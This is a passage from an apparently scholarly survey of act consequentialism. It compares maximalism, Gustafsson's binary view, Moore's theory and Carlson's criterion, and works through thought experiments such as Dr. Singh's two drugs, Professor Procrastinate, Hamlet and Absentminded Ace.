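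An actualist who says this will not accept Portmore's conclusion about what explains the permissions, because she denies that there are any. But her position is harder to defend here than in cases where one act follows another. Dr. Singh controls both hands at once, and the right-hand injection is deadly only because of what she is freely doing with her left. Smith's example of the driver in the tunnel had the same feature, and it led Smith to stop holding fixed what an agent is freely doing at the same time as the act being judged.

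### Brown's structure of acts

Brown observes that maximalists had usually assumed that acts have some structure without examining it carefully. Nair adopts Brown's account and sets it out formally. Entailment puts the acts available to an agent at a given time in an order with three properties:

- Every act entails itself.
- If X entails Y and Y entails Z, then X entails Z.
- If two acts entail each other, they are the same act.

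We can also combine acts using "and", "or" and "not". If X and Y are acts, then so are doing both, doing at least one of them, and not doing X. Acts combined in this way form a Boolean algebra. It contains one impossible act, which we can describe as walking and not walking, and which entails every other act. We have to exclude this act when defining maximal acts, so an act is maximal if it is possible and no other possible act entails it.

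This structure lets us prove that, for every act available to the agent, a maximal act entails either doing it or not doing it. A maximalist would otherwise have to assume this. Let M be a maximal act and X any act that M doesn't entail. The agent can then do M without doing X, so M-and-not-X is a possible act. It entails M, and the only possible act that entails M is M itself, so M-and-not-X is M. M therefore entails not doing X.

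It follows that an agent can't do two different maximal acts. If she could do M and N together, M-and-N would be a possible act that entails each of them. Because M and N are maximal, M-and-N would then be the same act as each of them, so M and N would be the same act.

Suppose also that the number of acts is finite. Then everything the agent does, taken together, is a maximal act, so she can't avoid doing one. The maximal acts are therefore jointly exhaustive and mutually exclusive, which were Bergström's two conditions on an alternative-set. Only one alternative-set consists entirely of maximal acts, because the agent could avoid any smaller set of them by doing a maximal act it leaves out. So a maximalist doesn't have to choose between several equally detailed sets, but still has to explain why the most detailed one is relevant.

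Closure also follows, so a maximalist doesn't need it as a separate principle. If X is permissible, some permissible maximal act entails X. If X entails Y, that maximal act also entails Y, so Y is permissible.

The argument for inheritance is similar. An act is obligatory if not doing it is wrong, which means that no permissible maximal act entails not doing it. Every maximal act entails either doing it or not doing it, so all the permissible ones entail doing it. They therefore also entail anything that doing it entails. So if Tom ought to commute and teach, he ought to commute. As long as at least one maximal act is permissible, nothing can be both obligatory and wrong.

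Nair calls the assumptions behind this structure substantive and potentially controversial, though many philosophers accept them without saying so. One reason for hesitation is that allowing "or" makes mailing-or-burning a letter an act, which revives Alf Ross's puzzle. Portmore (2015), in *Morality, Rationality, and Performance Entailment*, lists the puzzle among the worries about maximalism. The obligation to mail-or-burn the letter sounds odd, but a maximalist can reply that mailing-or-burning it is permissible only because mailing it is. Burning the letter remains wrong because no permissible maximal act entails it.

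### Whether there is always a maximal act

The structure doesn't guarantee that there are any maximal acts. If an agent has infinitely many options, it might always be possible to make an act more specific. Punching a bag softly is a version of punching it, and punching it softly with the right fist is a version of punching it softly, and it isn't obvious where this ends.

Portmore (2015) replies in *Maximalism and Rational Control* that we can describe a punch as precisely as we like but can't control it that precisely. Someone can decide which fist to use and roughly how hard to hit, but she can't decide to hit with exactly 100.0002 newtons. Hitting with exactly that force therefore isn't one of her options, although it may be what she does. People also live for a finite time, so they can't keep adding later acts forever.

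This reply implies that a maximal act doesn't fully specify what happens. A soft punch with the right fist could land with many different forces, and the agent can't choose among them. An actualist therefore still needs a fact about how the punch would land, so Hájek's doubts about such facts apply to maximal acts too.

Thinking of large numbers is a harder case. Thinking of a number greater than 4 entails thinking of a number greater than 3, which entails thinking of a number greater than 2. If someone can think of any number, however large, no act in this series is maximal. Portmore suspects that there are numbers nobody can think of, but he avoids relying on this by loosening the definition. An option also counts as maximal if the only options that entail it are equivalent to it in every way that matters morally or practically. Suppose you will win a million dollars if and only if you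 think of a number greater than 10. Thinking of 11, 12 or 13 would be equally good, so each counts as maximal, and you have infinitely many permissible options.

The looser definition doesn't help if larger numbers are always better. Portmore imagines that God will give you and your loved ones as many days in heaven as the number you think of. Whatever number you think of, you could just as easily have done better by thinking of the next one. Portmore accepts that every option is then impermissible, and thinks this is the right answer.

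The problem may not come from judging only maximal acts. Thinking of exactly 12 doesn't entail thinking of exactly 11, so thinking of each exact number could be a separate maximal act, and none of these acts would be the best. Any theory that requires an act to be at least as good as every alternative would then have the same difficulty, whatever its account of alternatives.

### Forming an intention now or later

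In *Combinative consequentialism and the problem of act versions*, Gustafsson argues that maximalists can't give the right prescriptions in some cases where the timing of an intention matters. Someone can intend one act and decide on a later act when the time comes, or she can intend both from the start. Even if she does the same things either way, the consequences can differ.

Portmore restates the objection with a story about two boxes. You first choose whether to take part. If you agree, you will later take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or both that box and an opaque one. You don't know what is in the opaque box, and it could be a $1,000,000 debt that you would have to pay. Before you take anything, you learn that the opaque box contains $1 if you intended to take both boxes when you agreed to take part, and $1,000,001 if you didn't.

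| What you do | When you form the intention to take both | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Take part and take both boxes | After you learn what the opaque box may contain | $1,001,001 |
| Take part and take both boxes | When you agree to take part | $1,001 |
| Take part and take the transparent box | Never | $1,000 |
| Don't take part | Never | $0 |

Someone who forms the intention early ends up a million dollars worse off, and it was up to her when to form it. It seems a good theory should tell her to wait. But she performs the same voluntary acts whether or not she waits. If only voluntary acts are options, a maximalist can tell her to take part and take both boxes, but can't tell her when to form the intention.

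We might reply that forming an intention is a voluntary act too. Portmore rejects this using Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. Suppose you will receive a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for several days. Whether you get the money depends only on the intention, so by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink the toxin. Knowing this, you can't form the intention, however much you would like to.

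Portmore instead drops the assumption that all options are voluntary acts. We sometimes ought to apologize sincerely, which requires feeling sorry, and nobody can feel sorry simply by deciding to. We control such attitudes by recognizing and responding to reasons, which Portmore calls rational control. If everything under our rational control counts as an option, a maximal option combines acts and attitudes. Forming the intention early and forming it late then belong to different maximal options, and a maximalist can require the better one.

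This answers the objection as Portmore states it, but the theory now needs a standard for judging attitudes as well as acts. Portmore suggests that a permissible maximal option should contain all and only the fitting attitudes, along with the acts that would do the most good if the agent had those attitudes. By this standard, the early intention is bad because committing to a box that may contain an enormous debt is reckless. Portmore added the possible debt to Gustafsson's case so that even people who deny that the benefits of an intention are reasons to form it would agree that the agent should wait.

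Without the debt, the early intention would still cost a million dollars, but it might not be reckless, and Portmore's standard might no longer rule it out. A stricter consequentialist could judge the whole combination of acts and attitudes by its outcome, and so favor waiting in both versions. But she would then have to treat an intention's profitability as a reason for having it. Gustafsson himself abandons maximalism and compares exhaustive combinations of acts.

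### The golfer and the limits of control

Alejandro is about to tee off when a demon makes him an offer. If he doesn't tee off, nothing will happen. If he tees off and slices the ball, the demon will kill everyone. If he tees off without slicing, everyone will receive a tiny reward. He slices about half the time, whether he tries to or not.

Teeing off without slicing would have the best outcome. If it is one of his maximal acts, it is permissible, and so is teeing off, since he has to tee off to do it. But it would be outrageous for him to risk slicing for a tiny reward.

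Portmore replies that Alejandro can tee off while trying not to slice, but teeing off *without slicing* isn't one of his options, because he doesn't control whether he slices. Teeing off while trying not to slice is too risky to be permissible. Portmore holds that even if Alejandro tees off and the ball happens to go straight, not slicing wasn't one of his options, because people sometimes do things that were not under their control.

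Trying counts as too risky only if we evaluate maximal acts by the chances of their outcomes. If we evaluate them by what would actually happen, and the ball would go straight if he tried, then teeing off while trying not to slice has the best outcome, and he ought to do it. Limiting his options to what he controls doesn't by itself rule that out.

The same requirement of control separates Portmore's view from the possibilism of Fred Feldman and Michael Zimmerman. They hold, roughly, that a person can do something later if some series of intentions would lead her to do it and she could form each one when its time came. Portmore tests this with Saru, a five-year-old playing with a keyboard. Millions of lives depend on his sending the National Institutes of Health an email that explains how to cure cancer. On Feldman and Zimmerman's account, typing out the cure is one of Saru's options, because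 he could intend to press each of the right keys in turn, and so he ought to do it. Portmore finds this absurd, because nothing Saru can do or intend now would lead him to complete the email.

We can't define control simply as succeeding if one tries, though. Portmore describes Albert, a genius who tries to solve an easy problem on a math test but overthinks it and gets it wrong. He could and should have got it right. The difference seems to be that Albert was able to see the simple solution but didn't, whereas nothing Alejandro could notice or consider would stop the ball from slicing.

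Many cases fall between these two. Suppose a much better golfer slices only one drive in a thousand. Her skill makes it plausible that she controls whether she slices. But if teeing off without slicing is one of her options, it has the best outcome, so she may tee off despite a one-in-a-thousand chance that the demon will kill everyone. To avoid this conclusion, a maximalist has to say that she lacks the option despite her skill. The standard of control may then have to be so high that many things we ordinarily say people can do aren't options for them.

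### Small acts and long plans

A maximalist's explanations can also seem out of proportion to the acts they explain. Suppose it is permissible for you to brush your teeth before bed. The obvious reason is that brushing prevents tooth decay. Under maximalism, the reason is that some permissible maximal act includes brushing, and that act may cover everything else you can now settle about your future. A plan for the rest of your life seems to have little to do with whether you may brush your teeth. Gustafsson objects more generally to explaining the status of maximal acts differently from that of all other acts.

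Portmore replies by changing the circumstances. If the only brush available had wire bristles, brushing would damage your teeth more than not brushing, so you ought not to brush. Or suppose a demon would kill you and your family unless you drank orange juice immediately after brushing. Drinking the juice would damage your enamel more than not brushing, and refusing it would be far worse. No way of brushing and then continuing with the evening would be permissible, so brushing would be wrong. Portmore concludes that when brushing is permissible, it is because some complete way of doing it is permissible.

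These examples don't favor maximalism as much as Portmore suggests, because a direct theorist can explain them too. If only the wire brush is available, brushing would have a worse outcome than not brushing, so a direct theory also implies that it is wrong. The same is true in the orange juice case. The theories disagree when someone has both an ordinary brush and a wire one and would use the wire one. A maximalist says she may brush her teeth, since she could use the ordinary brush, while an actualist with a direct theory says she may not. This case has the same structure as the doctor's choice, so the reply depends on the argument about the doctor and adds little to it.

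A better reply is that tooth decay still matters to the maximalist's explanation. Suppose brushing affects nothing except your teeth. Any plan that leaves out brushing is then worse than an otherwise identical plan that includes it, because brushing prevents decay. The best plans therefore include brushing, and whatever else they include makes no difference to whether you may brush. Later acts affect the verdict only when their value or availability depends on whether you brush, as it does when the demon is waiting with the orange juice.

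The length of these plans depends on how much we can control in advance. A possibilist ranks whole lives and, as Gustafsson notes, prescribes only acts that belong to the best life still open to the agent. On Portmore's account, a maximal option includes only what the agent can now ensure by responding to her reasons. At bedtime, that may include brushing her teeth and going straight to bed, but probably not what she will do next year.

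## Comparing each act with its omission or its rivals

Unlike maximalists, direct theorists judge every act by its own outcome, however specific the act is. They still have to say what to compare each act with, which could be only its omission or every act that the agent can't do together with it.

### Doing an act or leaving it undone

Gustafsson defends the view that each act competes only with its omission, and calls it binary act consequentialism:

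- An act is obligatory if and only if doing it would have a better outcome than omitting it.
- An act is permissible if and only if doing it would not have a worse outcome than omitting it.
- An act is wrong if and only if doing it would have a worse outcome than omitting it.

Omitting an act counts as an act here, and its outcome is whatever would happen if the agent didn't do the act. In the example of the walk, not walking has a value of 2 and is obligatory, because if the agent walked she would be silent, which has a value of only 1. Each act belongs to exactly one pair, so the more detailed set, relative to which not walking was wrong, no longer applies, and no act can get two conflicting verdicts. But walking and talking has a value of 3, which is better than anything that would happen if she didn't do it, so it is obligatory too.

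Gustafsson (2018), in *Bentham's Binary Form of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, attributes the view to Jeremy Bentham. Many commentators instead read Bentham as requiring only that an act produce more pleasure than pain. Suppose some medicine would cause one unit of pain and refusing it would cause two. On that reading, taking the medicine and refusing it are both wrong, since each produces more pain than pleasure. But Bentham held that we may inflict an evil, such as a punishment, to exclude a greater one. Gustafsson points to a passage in which Bentham says to apply the principle of utility by weighing the pleasures and pains that are likely if someone does an act against those that are likely if she doesn't. By that test, taking the medicine is right.

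Bentham's text is not entirely clear. Sverdlik (2023), in *Bentham's Chapter I*, thinks that Bentham's main formulation of 1780 seems not to require maximizing happiness, but concludes that on balance Bentham believed it did. The binary reading also raises a puzzle, because Bentham called the greatest happiness the right end of human action, yet an act can be better than its omission and still be far from the best available.

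### Hamlet's two obligations

Bergström tested the binary view on Hamlet, who can live and marry Ophelia, live without marrying her, or die. Gustafsson assigns these values:

| What Hamlet does | Value |
|---|---|
| Lives and marries Ophelia | 3 |
| Dies | 2 |
| Lives and doesn't marry Ophelia | 1 |

Hamlet is in fact going to live and not marry Ophelia, and this outcome has a value of 1. If he died, the outcome would have a value of 2, so he ought to die. If he married Ophelia, it would have a value of 3, so he also ought to marry her, but he can't do both.

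Bergström objected that this violates the principle that "ought" implies "can". Gustafsson replies that Hamlet can do each of the things he ought to do, just not both. The case does violate a stronger principle, that two acts are never both obligatory if the agent can't do them together. Erik Carlson defends this principle by arguing that a moral theory should guide a fully informed agent, and that incompatible instructions don't help anyone decide.

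Gustafsson answers that one can avoid violating an obligation either by fulfilling it or by acting so that it doesn't exist. If Hamlet lived and married Ophelia, it would be false that he would stay unmarried if he lived. Living would then have a value of 3 and dying a value of 2, so he would have no obligation to die. Whether dying is obligatory thus depends on what he does, contrary to normative invariance.

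The table below shows the verdicts for each course he might take, assuming that if he died, it would still be true that he would have stayed unmarried had he lived.

| What Hamlet does | Verdict on living or dying | Verdict on marrying or not marrying |
|---|---|---|
| Lives and marries | Living is obligatory | Marrying is obligatory |
| Dies | Dying is obligatory (2 against 1) | Not marrying is wrong (2 against 3) |
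| Lives and doesn't marry | Living is wrong (1 against 2) | Not marrying is wrong (1 against 3) |

In *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?*, Gustafsson distinguishes an obligation dilemma, in which two incompatible acts are both obligatory, from a moral dilemma, in which every act open to the agent would be wrong. Hamlet faces an obligation dilemma but not a moral dilemma, because he can avoid doing anything wrong, though only by living and marrying.

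In *Oughts, options, and actualism*, Jackson and Pargetter (1986) had already insisted that an ethical theory must not make it impossible for people to do everything they ought. A passage of theirs quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) applies the idea to Professor Procrastinate. She ought to decline only because she wouldn't write if she accepted. If she accepted and wrote, that reason would not hold, and she would have done everything she ought.

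In another of Bergström's examples, it would be best for Hamlet to marry Ophelia (value 3), second best to marry nobody (2), and worst to marry someone else (1). He is going to stay single, but if he married, he would marry someone other than Ophelia. The binary view implies that he ought not to marry and that he ought to marry Ophelia. Bergström called these conclusions "surely inconsistent", but they contradict each other only if the obligation to marry Ophelia implies an obligation to marry. That inference relies on inheritance, which Gustafsson rejects. The binary view never makes both an act and its omission obligatory, because each would have to be better than the other.

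Bergström had also complained that the theory doesn't identify which pair is relevant, and that it is arbitrary to ignore more detailed sets. Gustafsson answers both complaints by holding that every pair is relevant. The pair {live, die} leaves out marrying Ophelia, but another pair consists of living-and-marrying and its omission. If Hamlet dies, he omits to live and marry, and that omission is wrong. The better life he could have had therefore affects the evaluation of this omission, but not the evaluation of dying.

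### Why the best course involves no wrongdoing

What happened in Hamlet's case holds generally. Suppose an agent has finitely many complete courses of action, and that their values don't depend on which one she takes. Let *M* be the value of the best course, and suppose she takes a course with that value. Gustafsson proves by contradiction that nothing she does is wrong:

1. Suppose some act *x* that she does is wrong.
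2. Since she does *x*, its outcome is the actual outcome, which has the value *M*.
3. Since *x* is wrong, the outcome of not doing *x* would have a value greater than *M*.
4. If she didn't do *x*, she would take one of the other courses open to her, so that course has a value greater than *M*.
5. But no course open to her has a value greater than *M*.

The converse is also true. Suppose she takes a course with a value below *M*, and let *B* be a course with value *M*. She omits *B*, and the actual outcome of omitting it is worse than the outcome *B* would have had, so omitting *B* is wrong. An agent therefore avoids all wrongdoing if and only if she takes a best course. Gustafsson uses this result to explain how Bentham could compare each act only with its omission and still hold that we should aim at the greatest happiness.

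Suppose two courses tie for best, and the agent would take each one if she didn't take the other. Then neither is obligatory, since omitting it would be just as good. But it is obligatory to take one or the other, because everything else is worse.

The proof depends on the values staying fixed. Gustafsson describes cases in which the values would change with the agent's choice, so that every act open to her would be wrong if she did it. These cases are just as much a problem for maximalists, so they don't count against the binary view in particular.

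Maximalists agree that an agent does nothing wrong if and only if she takes a best course. The two theories therefore provide the same guidance to someone who wants to avoid all wrongdoing and considers her complete courses of action. They differ over particular acts. If Hamlet asked only whether to live or die, the binary answer would be that he ought to die, and he would do worse than he could if he followed it. Gustafsson accepts that the guidance comes from all the verdicts together and not from each one separately. That answers Carlson, but it means an agent can't safely act on a single verdict.

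### The grandfather and the arsenic

Jacob Ross gave a more disturbing example. Absentminded Ace is looking after his three-year-old granddaughter Emily, who asks for a glass of water. He is about to give her arsenic solution by accident, and she will drink it and die. He could instead give her water, or he could give her drain cleaner, bleach or ammonia, any of which would severely and permanently damage her mouth and throat but wouldn't kill her.

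Suppose the water has a value of 3, the drain cleaner, bleach and ammonia each have a value of 2, and the arsenic has a value of 1. If Ace didn't give Emily drain cleaner, he would give her arsenic. Giving her drain cleaner is therefore better than not giving it to her, so under the binary view it is obligatory. By the same reasoning, he ought to give her bleach, and he ought to give her ammonia.

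Ross objects that the theory makes terrible acts obligatory and makes too many acts obligatory. If a million options were less bad than the arsenic, Ace would be obligated to take each of them. Gustafsson replies to both points that a conscientious agent considers everything she ought to do. Ace also ought to give Emily water, and if he gives her drain cleaner instead, he wrongly fails to give her water. If he gives her water, none of the obligations to give her something harmful will exist. The number of these obligations doesn't matter, because he can avoid violating any of them by giving her water.

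This shows that Ace can't excuse himself by pointing to his obligation to give her drain cleaner. But Ross's complaint was that Ace has such an obligation at all. Gustafsson mainly blames actualism, and supports this with a variant in which Ace first decides whether to give Emily drain cleaner. If he doesn't, he will later choose between arsenic and water, and he would choose arsenic. Suppose he can't now control the later choice. His maximal acts are then giving her drain cleaner (2) and not giving it to her (1), so an actualist who is also a maximalist must agree that he ought to give her drain cleaner.

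The variant differs from Ross's case, however, in what Ace controls. In Ross's case he could hand Emily the water immediately, but when he makes the first choice in the variant, he can't yet ensure that she gets water, so drain cleaner is the best he can then bring about. A maximalist can therefore say that giving her drain cleaner is wrong in Ross's case and obligatory in the variant. Under the binary view it is obligatory in both. Actualism alone doesn't explain the binary view's verdict in Ross's case, since an actualist who compares maximal acts avoids it.

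### One explanation of wrongness or two

Gustafsson also has a positive argument for the binary view. It starts from two principles that he takes to be true by the meaning of the words:

- Doing an act is obligatory if and only if not doing it is wrong.
- Not doing an act is obligatory if and only if doing it is wrong.

Bentham endorsed both principles, which philosophers already knew in the fourteenth century. They follow immediately from the binary view. An act is better than its omission if and only if the omission is worse than the act, so one comparison determines the status of both.

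Suppose we apply the consequentialist criterion only to Hamlet's three maximal acts in Bergström's original case. Dying is wrong, because it is worse than living and marrying Ophelia. So, by the second principle, living is obligatory. But living can't be one of the three acts we compared, because two of them are versions of it. The comparison therefore doesn't directly explain why living is obligatory.

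If the maximalist stops there, her theory is incomplete. She could add that living is obligatory because Hamlet can't do everything he ought to do without living, but Gustafsson calls the resulting account "splintered". On this account, dying is wrong because its outcome is worse than that of another maximal act, while not marrying Ophelia is wrong because no permissible maximal act entails it. If the two acts are wrong in the same sense, it would be strange if they were wrong for such different reasons. The second explanation also seems to depart from the consequentialist idea that we judge an act by its own outcome.

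If one tries to avoid this by putting an act and its omission into separate detailed sets, both can turn out to be wrong. Suppose someone can go out to a concert (value 4) or a pub (1), or stay in and read (3) or watch television (2). If she went out, she would go to the pub, and if she stayed in, she would watch television. Going out is wrong because she would end up at the pub (1) when she could have stayed in and read (3). Staying in is wrong because she would end up watching television (2) when she could have gone to the concert (4). By the two principles, both are also obligatory.

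Gustafsson concludes that an act and its omission must belong to the same set of alternatives. The members of a set must exclude one another, and the agent always does either the act or its omission, so the set can have no third member, as the binary view holds.

A maximalist can resist the charge by defining an act as obligatory if and only if no permissible maximal act entails its omission, as Brown's account of the structure of acts made clear. The maximalist's verdicts then satisfy both principles, and the charge concerns only how she explains them.

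She can also offer a single explanation for all acts by adopting the formula that Portmore rejected, on which any act, maximal or not, is permissible if and only if some best maximal act entails it. A maximalist could accept this formula if she finds a split account more troubling than Portmore's objection.

Another possibility is to judge combinations of acts by their outcomes and derive the status of every individual act from those combinations. Gustafsson concedes that his own earlier theory, combinative consequentialism, may avoid the charge in this way, though he thinks it is no longer a form of act consequentialism. That may not matter much to someone who mainly wants the right verdicts.

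She could also accept the split and defend it with Portmore's case of the two drugs, in which each injection seems permissible only because giving both is. The binary view offers a unified explanation, but it forbids each injection even though the doctor could give both and complete the cure. Simplicity is the best reason to accept the binary view, but its verdicts about Ace and the doctor make the case for it much weaker.

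### Comparing an act with everything that excludes it

Gustafsson's argument assumes that alternatives come in sets of mutually exclusive acts. Nair drops this assumption and counts any option as an alternative to an act if the agent can't do both. This relation isn't transitive. Walking while talking excludes not walking, and not walking excludes walking, but walking while talking doesn't exclude walking. Bergström assumed that the relation was transitive, so he had to sort acts into sets and ask which sets were relevant. That question doesn't arise if we compare each act with every option that excludes it.

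Using this comparison to define both obligation and permission creates a different difficulty. Procrastinate may not accept, because declining is better (2 against 1), and she may not decline, because accepting and writing is better (3 against 2). But neither accepting nor declining is obligatory, since neither is better than all its alternatives. The link between obligation and wrongness therefore fails, which is the kind of problem Gustafsson's argument would lead us to expect.

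Nair restores the link by using outcomes to define only one of the two notions and defining the other in terms of it. This gives three theories, all of which imply that Procrastinate ought to accept and write:

- **Bentham's theory:** an act is obligatory if and only if it is better than its omission. Procrastinate ought to decline, and accepting is wrong.
- **Moore's theory:** an act is obligatory if and only if it is better than every alternative. Neither accepting nor declining is obligatory, so both are permissible.
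- **The "not worse" theory:** an act is permissible if and only if it is not worse than any alternative. Neither accepting nor declining is permissible, so both are obligatory.

Nair takes the second from G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) and the third from more recent work. The table shows which principles each theory keeps, with maximalism added for comparison. Agglomeration is the principle that if an agent ought to do one act and ought to do another, she ought to do both.

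| Principle | Bentham's theory | Moore's theory | "Not worse" theory | Maximalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | No | No | No | Yes |
| Agglomeration | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent can do any two obligatory acts together | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| An act and its omission are never both obligatory | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Every obligatory act is permissible | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

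The column for maximalism assumes that at least one maximal act is permissible. An act is then obligatory if and only if every permissible maximal act entails it. If *A* and *B* are each obligatory, every permissible maximal act entails doing both, so doing both is obligatory and the agent can do it.

All three direct theories violate inheritance. Under Bentham's and Moore's theories, Procrastinate ought to accept and write, but it is not the case that she ought to accept. The "not worse" theory implies that she ought to decline, which entails not accepting-and-writing. But under that theory accepting and writing is permissible, so she has no obligation to avoid it.

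Bentham's theory also violates agglomeration, because Procrastinate ought to accept and write, and also ought to decline, but she can't do both. Moore's theory avoids such conflicts because two incompatible acts could both be obligatory only if each were better than the other, which is impossible.

Showing that Moore's theory keeps agglomeration takes more work. Here is a shortened version of Nair's proof. Suppose *A* and *B* are both obligatory, and let *v*(*A*) be the value of *A*'s outcome.

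1. If the agent would do *A* without *B*, the outcome of *A* is the outcome of an act that excludes *B*. Since *B* is obligatory, *v*(*B*) > *v*(*A*).
2. Likewise, if she would do *B* without *A*, then *v*(*A*) > *v*(*B*).
3. These can't both be true, so she would do both acts if she did at least one of them. That act has the same outcome as doing both, and by steps 1 and 2 its value is at least as high as the other's. So doing both is at least as good as *A* and at least as good as *B*.
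4. Let *C* be any act that excludes doing both. If she did *C*, she would omit at least one of *A* and *B*. The outcome of *C* is then the outcome of an act that excludes the one she omits, which is obligatory and therefore better than *C*.
5. Doing both is at least as good as that obligatory act, so it is better than *C*.

Nair's results show that actualists who judge every act by its own outcome need to give up only inheritance, which Nair counts in favor of Moore's theory. Philosophers had often supposed that such actualists must give up agglomeration and accept conflicting obligations. The results also refute the claim that every actualist must say that bad character can give people obligations to do bad things, since Procrastinate has no obligation to decline under Moore's theory.

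Moore's theory has its own awkward result, which is that Procrastinate ought to accept and write but may decline, even though declining makes it impossible to do what she ought. Nair proves that, given the link between obligation and permission, any theory without inheritance has this kind of result in some possible case.

Ross's example shows the problem more clearly. Under Moore's theory, Ace has no obligation to give Emily drain cleaner, because giving her water is better. But he has no obligation to refrain either, because if he refrained he would give her arsenic. By the link between permission and obligation, he may therefore give her drain cleaner. If we instead say that an act is permissible when no alternative is better, giving her drain cleaner is wrong, but so is not giving it to her. Moore's theory improves on the binary view by removing the obligation to harm her, but only maximalism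 makes the harmful act wrong and refraining from it obligatory.

### Using a different set for each question

Jackson and Pargetter tried to keep both the binary comparison and the maximalist one. In a passage that *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes, they make the set of options depend on the question. To find out whether an agent ought to do a given act, we compare it with what she would do instead. To find out what she ought to do at a given time, we compare all the most specific acts open to her, or at least all those that differ in relevant ways.

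Suppose Procrastinate can now decide both whether to accept and whether to write. If we ask whether she ought to decline, we compare declining (value 2) with accepting (value 1) and conclude that she ought to decline. But if we ask what she ought to do, we compare accepting and writing, accepting without writing, and declining, and conclude that she ought to accept and write.

Gustafsson argues that this view is inconsistent because declining belongs to both sets. Declining is not wrong relative to the pair, but it is wrong relative to the three maximal acts, because accepting and writing is better. If both comparisons determine wrongness in the same sense, declining is both wrong and not wrong.

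Jackson and Pargetter could reply that the two questions involve different senses of "ought", so the verdicts don't contradict each other. Gustafsson then asks why the binary comparison should fix one sense and the maximalist comparison the other, when we could just as well match them the other way round. The reply removes the contradiction but leaves open which sense Procrastinate should act on.

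Ralph Wedgwood objects to using the binary comparison even for questions about a single act. On his view, an agent ought not to do something awful when she could do something much better, even if she would otherwise do something worse still. So the option of giving Emily water is relevant to whether Ace ought to give her drain cleaner, even though he isn't going to give her water.

*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* treats this disagreement as merely verbal. Everyone agrees that drain cleaner is better than arsenic and that Ace ought to give Emily water. The only open question is which comparison we mean when we ask whether he ought to give her drain cleaner.

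That is right about the ranking of the outcomes. But the choice of comparison makes a practical difference to anyone who refuses to do what is wrong and checks acts one at a time. If Ace checked only whether it would be wrong to give Emily drain cleaner, he could go ahead under the binary comparison but not under the maximalist one.

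## When rightness depends on what is done

Under the binary view, Hamlet was obligated to die, but he wouldn't have been if he had married Ophelia. A theory with this feature violates normative invariance, the principle that an act's moral status doesn't depend on which acts the agent does in the situation.

Theories that judge each act by its own outcome easily produce violations. Suppose that in the case of Dr. Singh and her two drugs, curing the patient with both drugs has a value of 3, giving him neither has a value of 2, and killing him with just one has a value of 1. If she gives both, the outcome of giving drug A has a value of 3. If she gives neither, then giving A would have meant giving it alone, with a value of 1. Giving A may therefore be right in the first case and wrong in the second, even though only her own conduct differs between them.

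Bykvist (2007) grants in *Violations of normative invariance* that it seems paradoxical for an act's rightness to depend on whether the agent does it, but argues that this dependence is not paradoxical in itself. Anyone who rejects a theory for violating invariance therefore needs a further reason, and Erik Carlson has offered one.

### Whether guidance requires invariance

Carlson (1995), in *Consequentialism Reconsidered*, defends invariance with the same demand he used against conflicting obligations, that a theory should guide a fully informed agent. Gustafsson quotes the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

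1. If a theory violates invariance, the facts that determine whether an act is right include facts about what the agent will do.
2. So an agent who knows all the relevant facts knows, at least in part, what she will do.
3. Nobody can deliberate about what to do if she already knows what she will do.
4. So a fully informed agent can't use the theory to decide.

Gustafsson replies that the agent doesn't need to know what she will do. Dr. Singh needs only the values of her four courses of action: giving both drugs, only A, only B, or neither. From these she can work out that if she gave both, nothing she did would be wrong. That is enough to guide her and, as in Hamlet's case, the guidance comes from all the verdicts taken together.

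This reply mostly lowers Carlson's standard instead of meeting it. Carlson wanted the theory to be usable by someone who knows everything relevant, but the doctor in the reply can use it because she knows less than that. Suppose she also knows that she is going to give just one drug. Gustafsson thinks she can still see that giving both is the only way to avoid wrongdoing. She knows she won't follow this advice, but that is her fault and not a fault in the advice. This seems right, since advice to quit smoking can be good even if the smoker is certain he won't quit.

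Moving to subjective obligations doesn't restore invariance. If the theory judges an act by what the agent expects to happen, the status of giving drug A varies with Dr. Singh's prediction about what she will do with her other hand. As Gustafsson points out, this violates the parallel principle that an act's status doesn't depend on the agent's predictions about what she will do.

### The least specific act that is always optimal

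In his own theory, Carlson counts every act the agent can do as an alternative, including acts she can do together. The standard criterion of obligation then fails. If Dr. Singh gives both drugs, giving both and giving A have the same outcome. Neither is better, so by that criterion neither is obligatory. Carlson accepts that he has to modify the criteria of obligation, rightness and wrongness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the replacement test, which an act passes if it is *invariably optimal*, meaning optimal no matter what the agent does at the time. Giving both drugs passes because its value would be 3 whatever Dr. Singh in fact did. Giving A fails because its value would be only 1 if she in fact gave neither drug.

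Now suppose she could hum while injecting, and that humming affects nobody. Giving both drugs while humming is invariably optimal, and so is giving both in silence. She can't both hum and stay silent, so a theory shouldn't make every invariably optimal act obligatory. If exactly one invariably optimal act is least specific, Carlson makes only that act obligatory. In this case, it is giving both drugs.

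The separate parts of the obligatory act have no moral status. Dr. Singh ought to give both drugs, but giving A is not obligatory, permissible or wrong. This avoids the contradiction that Castañeda found, because the theory never derives an obligation to give A. But a nurse who asks whether the doctor may inject A gets no answer, which is odd when the doctor can't do what she ought to do without injecting it.

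Bykvist (2002), in *Alternative actions and the spirit of consequentialism*, objects that Carlson's theory is not a form of act consequentialism, although Carlson meant it to preserve the spirit of the view. The doctor's case gives some support to this objection. Giving both drugs and giving both while humming are equally good, yet only the first is obligatory, so the difference must depend on something besides outcomes. The theory's verdict on giving A also doesn't depend on that act's outcome.

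### Acts one can intend and combinations of acts

Bykvist limits the alternatives instead of changing the criterion of obligation. He builds on Holly Smith's theory, in which, as Cohen and Timmerman explain, an agent can do something in the relevant sense only if she can now intend to do it and the intention would succeed. Dr. Singh could intend to give both drugs, and if she did, she would give them. So giving both is one of her alternatives, and it is the best of them. Nair classes the result as a maximalist theory, or something very close to one.

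Portmore objects to tying options to intentions. Suppose there will be exactly two sticks of butter in your fridge tomorrow. You can intend to look, and if you looked you would come to believe that there are two. But you can't now intend to form that belief, because nobody forms beliefs at will. So on Bykvist's account, forming it tomorrow is not one of your options. Portmore finds this implausible. Excluding the belief matters little in this example, though, because looking in the fridge is still an option and leads to the same belief.

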